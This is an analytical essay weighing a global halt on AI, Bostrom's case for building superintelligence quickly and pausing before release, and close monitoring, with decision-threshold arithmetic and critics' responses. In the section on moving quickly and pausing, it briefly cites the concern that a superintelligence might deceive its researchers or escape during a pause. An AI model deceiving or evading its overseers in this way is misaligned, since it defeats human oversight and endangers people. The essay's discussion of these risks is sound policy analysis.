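The case for a halt doesn't depend on near-certainty if extinction is bad enough. Suppose a needless halt costs 1 unit of welfare and extinction costs 1,000. A halt that prevents extinction also costs 1, so its net benefit is 999, and the treatment threshold is

1 / (1 + 999) = 0.1%.

Most of the estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect are higher than that, although they cover somewhat different events and periods. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the estimated chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 is about 3%. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at about 10%, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.38%. Only Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, gives an estimate below the threshold, at less than 0.01%.

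The 0.1% threshold applies only if a halt always works. If a halt prevented one disaster in ten, the threshold would be about 1%. The 0.1% threshold also comes from comparing a halt with no restriction, rather than with the next strongest measure. Suppose that testing rules and pace limits cause a loss of 0.1 and prevent 60% of disasters, while a halt causes a loss of 1 and prevents 90%. The halt then adds a loss of 0.9 and prevents another 30% of disasters, each a loss of 1,000, so it is the better choice if the chance of disaster is above 0.9 / 300, or 0.3%. If the milder measures prevented 89% of disasters, that threshold would rise to 9%. With stakes this large, milder measures are better than a halt only if they are nearly as effective or the danger is very small.

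The essay *Stop AI* adds that even if extinction were impossible, other dangers would justify stopping, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power in authoritarian governments or AI companies. These dangers are probably more likely than extinction, but they are less bad and a society might recover from them, so they can't justify a threshold as low as 0.1%. Milder measures might also deal with some of them.

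### Why not wait for clear signs of danger?

Active surveillance, which means monitoring a disease instead of treating it immediately, makes sense only if treatment will still work later. Advocates of a halt doubt that this is true of AI risk. They argue that an engineer can learn from a collapsed bridge and build a better one, but nobody would survive a failed superintelligence to learn from it. A halt can be lifted if the danger turns out to be small, so it has quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more.

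Yudkowsky and Soares also expect clear symptoms to come too late, if at all. They reject a wait-and-see approach because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they give the example of AI systems that build smarter systems, which build still smarter ones, and this might leave little time to prepare for the decisive moment. For the same reason, they advise in their notes to the draft treaty against smaller steps that only keep open the option of stopping later.

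How reliable warnings would have to be to justify waiting depends on the chance of danger. Suppose the costs are still 1 for a halt and 1,000 for extinction, and a halt works equally well now or after a warning. If the chance of danger is 10%, waiting is better only if governments would receive a warning and act on it in time in more than 99% of dangerous cases. The threshold falls to about 90% if the chance is 1%, and to about half if it is 0.2%.

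Halting AI development would also be slow. The American government would have to reach an agreement with China, then bring in other countries and set up inspections. On the path MIRI describes, the two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them. Meanwhile, AI companies would be getting richer and the number of chips would be growing, which would make stopping harder. This delay is a good reason to set up the agreements and inspections early, but a weaker reason to halt now, because a government that could stop AI within weeks would need much less warning.

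### Counting future generations

On the *impersonal view*, which also counts people whose existence depends on choices made now, extinction is far more than a thousand times worse than a needless halt. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) works out the implications of this view.

He starts with an argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean 10²³ people who never live, or more than ten trillion per second. If the people were computer-simulated minds instead of biological humans, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

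The same numbers support putting safety first. Bostrom defines an existential risk as an event that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if humanity's future lasts even one billion, one percent of it is 10 million years. He therefore concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a 50-year halt would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than one in 20 million.

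Bostrom's definition matters for AI because a halt that never ended could also permanently curtail humanity's potential. Someone who takes the impersonal view hardly minds how long a delay lasts, but cares as much about whether it ends as about whether humanity survives. For her, a halt that removes a 1% risk of extinction but has a 2% chance of becoming permanent may be worse than no halt.

The conclusion also depends on the impersonal view. Bostrom says that on a *person-affecting view*, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, each living person would lose perhaps 40 years of life to extinction. Fast progress is then valuable in itself, because it might save people who would otherwise die of old age. His later comparison of superintelligence with a risky operation starts from this person-affecting view.

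### What a social planner would give up

Economists can estimate the stakes without counting lives that may never exist. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who has two options. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the economy's decisions. It either kills everyone at once or makes the economy grow by 30% a year forever. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year and values consumption C, measured in multiples of the minimum needed to stay alive, at

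u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where γ is again relative risk aversion, or how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Extinction counts as zero. The largest risk of extinction the planner would accept depends almost entirely on γ.

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Highest extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, because most estimates from people's behavior are above 1. At 1.5, u never exceeds 2, however rich people become. The future without an AI takeover is worth 99.7% of the one with 30% growth, so the planner has almost nothing to gain from the gamble. At 0.7, the value of unending growth is infinite, so any chance of getting it justifies the risk.

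The 0.28% figure also depends on how rich the model assumes people already are. The published results imply that it sets today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which people die, which is hard to believe. At 50 times that level, the same formula would give a threshold of about 9%, so the result supports a halt much less strongly than it appears to.

In a second calculation, Growiec and Prettner assume that nobody can stop AI and ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make it safe. With γ at 1, she would give up 87.5% every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This result is more robust than the first, since she would still give up about 75% if people today consumed 50 times the minimum. The sacrifice is still smaller than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30% a year makes up for an eightfold cut in about seven years. Growiec and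 Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but one can accept that without supporting a halt.

The planner can only build now or never. If she could also build later, once the risk was lower, she would accept less risk today than the table shows.

### Very large stakes and very small probabilities

Bostrom writes that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventually settling space outweighs any effect on its timing. Many people take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. If the stakes are large enough, the threshold falls so low that no evidence could put a risk below it. A one-in-a-billion chance that some physics experiment destroys the world would be enough reason to forbid the experiment, and whoever told the most extreme story would decide policy. Philosophers call the willingness to act on such tiny probabilities *fanaticism*.

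One solution is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but any cutoff is arbitrary. Somebody could also split a risk worth preventing into many small ones, each below the cutoff.

A better answer is to apply the same arithmetic to both options. A halt might also lead to disaster, for instance by causing a war over enforcement or by preventing the development of an AI that could have stopped a deadly pandemic. If a halt adds a chance q of something as bad as extinction, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.1% + q. With q at 1%, the chance of danger would have to exceed 1.1% to justify a halt. When both options could lead to enormous losses, the size of the losses largely cancels out, and the decision depends on which is more likely. Huge stakes can also be a reason to build, as they are for Growiec and Prettner's planner when she sees no limit to the value of wealth.

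Defenders of a halt can reply that the risk isn't tiny. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is the expected result, and even Ord's 10% is far above the probabilities that make fanaticism look absurd. The objection is stronger against someone who puts the danger at one in 10,000 and still wants a halt because extinction is so bad. At that level, nobody can tell whether AI or a halt is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

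### Can a halt be undone?

The low threshold depends on the assumption that a needless halt would do little harm because governments would lift it. Suppose instead that losing advanced AI forever would do 100 units of harm, and that a halt has a 20% chance of becoming permanent. The average harm from a needless halt then rises from 1 unit to 20.8, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 2%. If losing advanced AI forever were as bad as extinction, as it might be on the impersonal view, the threshold would be about 20%.

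Yudkowsky and Soares want a temporary halt. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they answer that it can't and shouldn't, since researchers would eventually find cheaper ways to build AI or somebody would get around the ban. They want to use the time to make people smarter through biotechnology, which would probably take decades, so that future researchers could build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. People who think superintelligence could cure ageing would count the deaths in the meantime as a harm of the halt.

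The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose would be hard to undo, though. The draft has no end date and does not say what evidence would allow development to resume. A single country could block an amendment, a rule meant to stop governments from weakening the treaty under short-term pressure. The executive council could loosen technical limits by majority vote, but only within the treaty's purpose. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the others could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence.

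Other proposals specify more clearly when a halt would end. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules, although it would also ban superintelligence. According to a signatory's commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, more than 800 prominent people have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is public consent and scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The regulator's opening would be easy to verify but would be little evidence of safety. Scientific consensus would be stronger evidence, but a few determined skeptics might be able to withhold it indefinitely.

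The powers used to enforce a halt could also remain after they are no longer needed. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Nora Belrose, who fears that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, and Matthew Barnett, who thinks an indefinite pause would need a worldwide police state. The paper replies that regulation could stifle one field while the rest of society carried on.

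For now the defenders have a good case, because few companies make the necessary equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* that one Dutch company, ASML, is the only seller of some of the key technology for making advanced chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends a different plan, compares chip rules with American controls on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, yet a month's supply of the sedative Xanax costs $14. But drug controls are useful even when some pills reach the black market, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want a system that never fails, which would probably have to be more intrusive.

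It would also have to become stricter as algorithms improved. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ within seven years. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into more efficient methods. In *Why a research ban?*, they warn that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures needed to stop them would be onerous and would fail sooner. A research ban is harder to verify than a ban on large data centers, because a few people can make progress with little equipment.

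If factories kept improving and producing chips during a halt, ending it could be dangerous. Companies could train far more powerful systems as soon as governments lifted the halt, and governments that foresaw this jump might never dare to lift it. MIRI's agreement would require factories that make AI chips to accept monitoring or shut down. Closing the factories would keep the stockpile of chips small, but the industry would need years to recover if AI turned out to be safe.

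## The case for building superintelligence soon and pausing before release

About 62 million people die every year, most of them from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could cure both, many people it might have saved would die during a long halt. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to reach superintelligence sooner. This is the *superintelligence as operation* analogy, in which a halt leaves the patient untreated. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view here, instead of the impersonal view he used in "Astronomical Waste".

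### The heart patient and the 97% rule

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some critics use, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of something. The operation might kill the patient, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Suppose he can expect to live six months without surgery and ten years after a successful operation. Surgery then raises his life expectancy if its chance of killing him is below 95%, because 5% of ten years is six months.

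Bostrom applies the same arithmetic to everyone alive today. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and the average person would live another 1,400 years. Suppose the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, and a launch has a chance x of killing everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

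(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

The general rule uses the *hazard* of death, meaning the chance per year that a living person dies. Let m₀ be the hazard today and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch. If a hazard stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by it, so m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ is 1/1,400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

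x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the highest acceptable risk rises from 97% to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life without improving its quality, the limit falls to 33%.

The rule generously assumes that any launch that doesn't kill everyone will deliver the long lives, but the result doesn't depend much on this. If a survivable launch had only a one-in-ten chance of extending life to 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the limit would still be 77%. The bigger weakness is that the rule compares launching now only with never launching. It leaves out the option of launching later, much as a heart patient may be able to wait for a better surgeon.

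### How long to wait for a safer operation

Bostrom next lets the launch date vary. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed share each year, while people go on dying at the current rate. If the risk today is p₀, then after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r is the continuous rate of safety progress. A 10% fall each year corresponds to r = 0.105. The average number of years a person has left is then

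E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, compare the gains and losses from waiting slightly longer when the risk stands at p. Safety work lowers the risk at a rate of r × p per year, and avoiding certain death at the launch is worth 1/m₁, or 1,400 years. People also get to live through the time they spend waiting. On the other side, a share m₀ of them die each year, and each of those loses a chance of 1 − p at 1,400 years. The gains and losses are equal when

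r × p / m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁,

and solving for p gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The best delay is the time that safety work needs to bring the risk from p₀ down to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk is already below p*, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If safety work reduces it by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which adds 7 years of life per person, or 8 counting the year itself. But 2.5% of people die in that year, and each loses a 50% chance at 1,400 years, an average loss of 17.5 years per person, so launching at once is better. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the first year of waiting gains about 75 years per person, and waiting remains better for 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19%. With that delay, life expectancy is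 about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch, although a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch. If safety work reduces the risk by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years and the risk at launch is 1%.

The table shows the risk at which the formula favors launching, and the best delay for four initial risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
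|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, an early launch is therefore best when progress is either slow or fast, and the longest delays come in between. When progress is slow, waiting loses more lives than it saves. When progress is fast, it is worth waiting for a much lower risk, but researchers reach that level quickly. An early launch is far more dangerous after slow progress than after fast progress, so a short recommended delay could mean a risk at launch of 1% or 50%.

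### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The calculation so far counts a year of life the same whether it comes next year or in a thousand years. If people care less about the distant future, the long lives after a successful launch are worth less to them, while the danger of dying at the launch remains immediate. At the 3% annual discount rate Bostrom uses in his main examples, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching then falls from 97% to 44%.

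A better quality of life after the launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner, because each year of waiting delays the improvement. This effect is limited because a better life after the launch also means people lose more if the launch kills them. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, waiting is best whenever the risk is above 34%, even if life after the launch would be infinitely good.

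Bostrom also assumes that most people wouldn't value a life 35 times as long 35 times as much. Few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He takes the value of x discounted, quality-adjusted years to be proportional to x^(1−γ) and sets γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone with these preferences would accept the gamble only if the chance of heads were above 60%.

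The next table adds these changes one at a time for an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Life-years only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

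Bostrom concludes that the adjustments change the best launch date but don't overturn the general pattern. This is fair if a year of safety research removes at least 10% of the risk of catastrophe. If it removes only 1%, the best choice ranges from an immediate launch to a delay of 29 years, depending on assumptions about which reasonable people disagree. Nobody has measured this rate.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

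The formula also assumes that safety work proceeds at a constant pace. Bostrom thinks it will go fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch but before they release it widely. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once that system exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. They will solve the easiest problems first, so progress will then slow.

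In his multiphase model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then at 25% a year for one year, at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that. If the system exists today, its initial risk is 50%, and the third rate is 5%, the best pause is 1.3 years, the combined length of the first two periods. The risk at launch is then 26%.

Bostrom runs eight scenarios, in which the system is 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away and the slower rates of progress vary. For an initial risk of 50%, the best pause ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years. Many of the results are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, because his schedule switches to a slower rate at those points. The model shows what would follow from a burst of safety progress, but it isn't evidence that such a burst will happen.

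If decision-makers can also speed up the system's development, doing so is often best. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, the risk is 50% today, and safety work cuts that risk by 5% a year until the system is built. The best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be 26%, compared with 20% if developers took the full five years and then paused for the same time. In Bostrom's model, the extra risk is worth taking because fewer people die while waiting for the system.

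The case for building superintelligence soon depends on pausing before release. Counting only life-years, building at once and pausing for 1.3 years gives an average of about 1,002 further years of life, compared with 960 for taking five years and then pausing. Without the pause, building at once gives 700, compared with 762 for taking five years. A company that hurried to build a capable system and then released it immediately because a competitor was close behind would therefore have made things worse by hurrying. Bostrom says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, which might be enough time for the first burst of safety work but not for a pause of more than a year.

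The model also places all of the danger at launch. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a superintelligence might deceive the people studying it or escape from them, so the pause might not be safe. The more of the danger arises before launch, the weaker the case for building superintelligence quickly.

### The same trade-off with other stakes

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites as a predecessor, asks when to launch if the only goal is for humanity to survive and reach its potential. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, could end humanity during the wait, and a safe superintelligence would remove them. It is best to launch when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is μ, and the risk of a bad launch falls at rate r, humanity should launch once the risk of a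 bad launch is below

μ / (μ + r).

This is almost Bostrom's formula for p*, with extinction in place of individual death, but the hazard is very different. With safety progress of 10% a year and a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the launch should wait until the risk is below about 1%, compared with 19% under Bostrom's formula. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is 38 years instead of 9.4. Whether the goal is to save living people or humanity as a whole affects the result more than most of Bostrom's other adjustments.

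Binder also noticed that a government that fears for its own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it will launch once the risk of launching falls below about 9%. A new safety technique that reduced that risk from 12% to 8% could then prompt a launch that humanity would be better off delaying.

The economist Charles Jones examines a society that accepts the danger for the sake of wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending the world in each year it runs. Society chooses how long to run it. If g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, it should continue as long as

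δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer they have more to lose and less to gain from extra wealth, so v rises. Society should stop when it reaches g / δ, which is 10.

How quickly that happens depends on relative risk aversion, γ, this time for consumption.

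| γ for consumption | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplies by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ is only 5, which is below today's 6, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up the 1% and 2% for illustration. But if raising the yearly risk by one percentage point can change the correct policy from 40 years of use to none, economic growth is a fragile reason to take the risk.

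Houlden (2024), in an extension also titled *The AI Dilemma*, assumes that the economy grows 2% a year without advanced AI, which strengthens the case for caution. In one of his cases, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. He also considers a six-month pause that would make the AI 5% or 10% less dangerous for as long as it runs. The pause helps when extra wealth keeps much of its value and either the planner cares strongly about the future or the safety gain is 10%. In the other cases, the harm from delaying growth outweighs the safety gain.

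The case for accepting large risks depends mainly on whether superintelligence would make people live much longer. In a richer version of Jones's model, which he presented in a talk summarized by Markus Academy (2023), society must either use the AI or shut it down. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of society's welfare without the AI to its welfare with it. Bostrom's 97% is calculated the same way, as 1 − 40/1,400. In Jones's setup with γ at 2, yearly welfare is 6 for an average American today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. If we ignore discounting and ordinary growth, infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%. If the AI also doubled people's remaining years, the limit would be 1 − 6/14, or 57%. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepted a risk of only 0.28% with γ at 1.5, but wealth was the only benefit she could expect.

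### Does the person-affecting view settle the answer?

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where it drew long criticism. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argues that the paper's choice of moral view determines its conclusion. He says the conclusion follows almost automatically if one assumes that humanity should gamble as much as it takes on immortality for the current generation, and that only AI can provide it. By the same reasoning, he adds, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of living forever.

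Bostrom replies that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out separately what each part implies. He adds that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

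Habryka's answer is strong because even modest concern for the future greatly lengthens the best delay. One reader reran Bostrom's simplest timing model and found a misprint in its table of delays. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months, and people can expect to live another 1,120 years. The reader then supposed that people would give up 10% of those years for the sake of future generations. They would still expect about 1,000 years, but the delay would grow to 11 years and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. The delay can grow this much because life expectancy hardly varies near the best date. Launching immediately would lower it by less than a year.

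Another commenter pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says the risk of doom can also mean the expected share of people killed. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would satisfy the 97% rule if the other 3% lived a little over 1,400 years. Bostrom responds that the rule shows only when life expectancy rises, which isn't enough to make a launch acceptable. He adds that the rule ignores how the gains and losses are distributed, and that there may be a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing a technology to progress. His response is reasonable, but it also means that nobody should cite the 97% as a risk worth taking.

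The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Bostrom leaves out much of what living people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Bostrom says that concern for children favors delay but concern for ageing parents favors speed, and he suggests in the paper that the two roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He says the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize the risk of extinction.

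The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this division too convenient. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he argues that someone who cares about future generations has that preference now, so an analysis of existing people's interests should include it. He guesses that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. People may answer differently when they or their parents are dying, but Bostrom doesn't show that they would accept anything close to the risks his models allow.

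### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's models give a failed launch a value of zero from that day on, as if everyone had died. One commenter argues that AI could produce something much worse than extinction, especially if its makers nearly succeed. A few powerful people might make the system obey them and use it to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Another commenter replies that the economic motive for servitude disappears once machines are better than people at everything, though this wouldn't stop rulers who enjoyed dominating others.

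Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than 97%, perhaps as high as 100%. This follows only if the survivors' lives would be worth living, and Bostrom does not consider the possibility that they wouldn't be.

The calculation is easy to extend. Let w be the chance of an outcome in which people live for 1,400 years and each year is as bad as a year after a successful launch would be good. Launching now is then better than never launching if

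x + 2w < 97%.

Each percentage point of w, the chance of an outcome worse than extinction, counts as much as two points of extinction risk, because it replaces a good outcome with an equally bad one. If the bad outcome were ten times as bad, each point would count as much as 11. A 5% chance of it would then lower the acceptable extinction risk from 97% to about 42%, and a 9% chance would rule out a launch altogether.

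These outcomes are a reason to wait only if waiting would make them less likely. Technical research during the wait might reduce the chance that a system torments people by mistake, but it would do little to stop a system from obeying a cruel owner. Waiting would reduce the second risk only if governments used the time to limit what any one person or company could do with such a system.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

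A patient has less reason to risk surgery if a drug could keep him alive. Similarly, people have less reason to risk building superintelligence soon if medicine could slow ageing without it. Several commenters think *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives this possibility too little weight. One complains that Bostrom examines eight scenarios for safety progress but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

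Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, because the wait would carry no more risk of death than about ten years does now. In the multiphase scenario with an initial risk of 50% and the system already built, a fall in mortality to 1/1,400 lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a lower discount rate of 1.5%, the pause becomes 14.9 years.

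Less dramatic medical progress would also favor a longer wait. If medicine raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 200, Bostrom's simple formula would favor launching once the risk fell to 4% instead of 19%. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay would be 24 years instead of 9.4. A more complete model would weight the delays by the chance of a breakthrough and specify when people would learn whether one was coming.

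Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a slower timetable, but says that progress has been slow and that expensive treatments might take a long time to reach most people. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, and he sees this as another reason to make any pause as late as possible. A halt now could delay the medicine that would make a long halt easier to bear. But existing AI may be enough to help biologists, and a halt that restricted only more capable systems would leave it available.

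Some commenters also suggest cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods work. But hardly anybody uses them, so they wouldn't save most of the people who die during a delay.

Mortality could also rise before the launch. Bostrom worries that systems just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. In the scenario above, with an initial risk of 20%, doubling the death rate once the system exists shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If the death rate changes suddenly around that time, he thinks it is more likely to rise than fall, because new treatments need long trials before they can reach the whole world.

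### What Bostrom declines to conclude

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He leaves the impersonal view for later work, along with questions such as the moral status of digital minds. He also notes that the old and the young have different interests in the timing, that nobody fully controls the date, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. A more elaborate version of his model, in which safety tests inform the decision, doesn't yield a fixed date.

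Kulveit expects people to ignore these limits and quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed. Bostrom concedes this is plausible. The economics blog Marginal Revolution featured the paper's abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract mentions the person-affecting view and the slogan about the harbor, but omits the statement that the analysis supports no particular policy.

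## The case for close monitoring and against strong early measures

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously would let development continue, watch it closely and keep strong restrictions in reserve, rather than halt it worldwide or rush to superintelligence. In *restriction as treatment*, this is active surveillance. Its supporters agree that governments should not yet put strong limits on frontier AI, but they have different reasons and would use the time differently.

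### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. A new method changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganize their work around those products. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised productivity, because factory owners had not yet redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

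The risk of harmful mistakes slows adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly predicted the disease from its treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep organizations cautious wherever errors do serious harm.

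Narayanan and Kapoor also reject threshold calculations for AI, because forecasters have no similar past events or precise models to work from and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They add that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their distrust of the estimates is fair, but a government that leaves AI unrestricted is still acting as if the probability of danger were below its treatment threshold.

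In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) instead propose resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. For example, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would hinder someone planning a biological attack with or without AI. Governments could pay security experts to find weaknesses in the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids.

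Some of the measures in *AI as Normal Technology* would help only if its view of AI is right. One is to promote open models, which anyone can download and modify. This gives more people the tools to defend themselves, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. But changing course would not undo earlier releases, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

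In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that extraordinary measures need special justification. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it responds to harms that nobody has yet seen, restricts companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, voluntary testing before release is mild, and they accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. Requiring a license to release a model would be much more extraordinary. They think restrictions could keep dangerous abilities out of general circulation for a few months at most, because open models are only a few months behind the best ones.

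Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have shifted their position since 2025, when they rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They are founding an organization, STABL, partly to test for this. They still believe that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

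### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) think there is a real possibility that AI will change society within ten years at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such AI systems will be able to do, but governments will have to oversee them, if only because of their military uses, and building the capacity to do so takes years. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid strict rules for now and to spend almost without limit on preparing.

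Under their plan, companies would report safety test results and security precautions to a government office. They estimate that a similar rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their employer has done nothing illegal. Governments would hire more experts than they currently need and help companies protect their models from theft, since a government can't control how people use a system that a rival has already stolen.

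Winter and Bullock argue that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worth paying for because the stakes are so high. Advocates of a halt reason the same way about small probabilities of extinction. This reasoning is safer for public spending than for a halt, because a government that wastes money on inspectors loses only the money.

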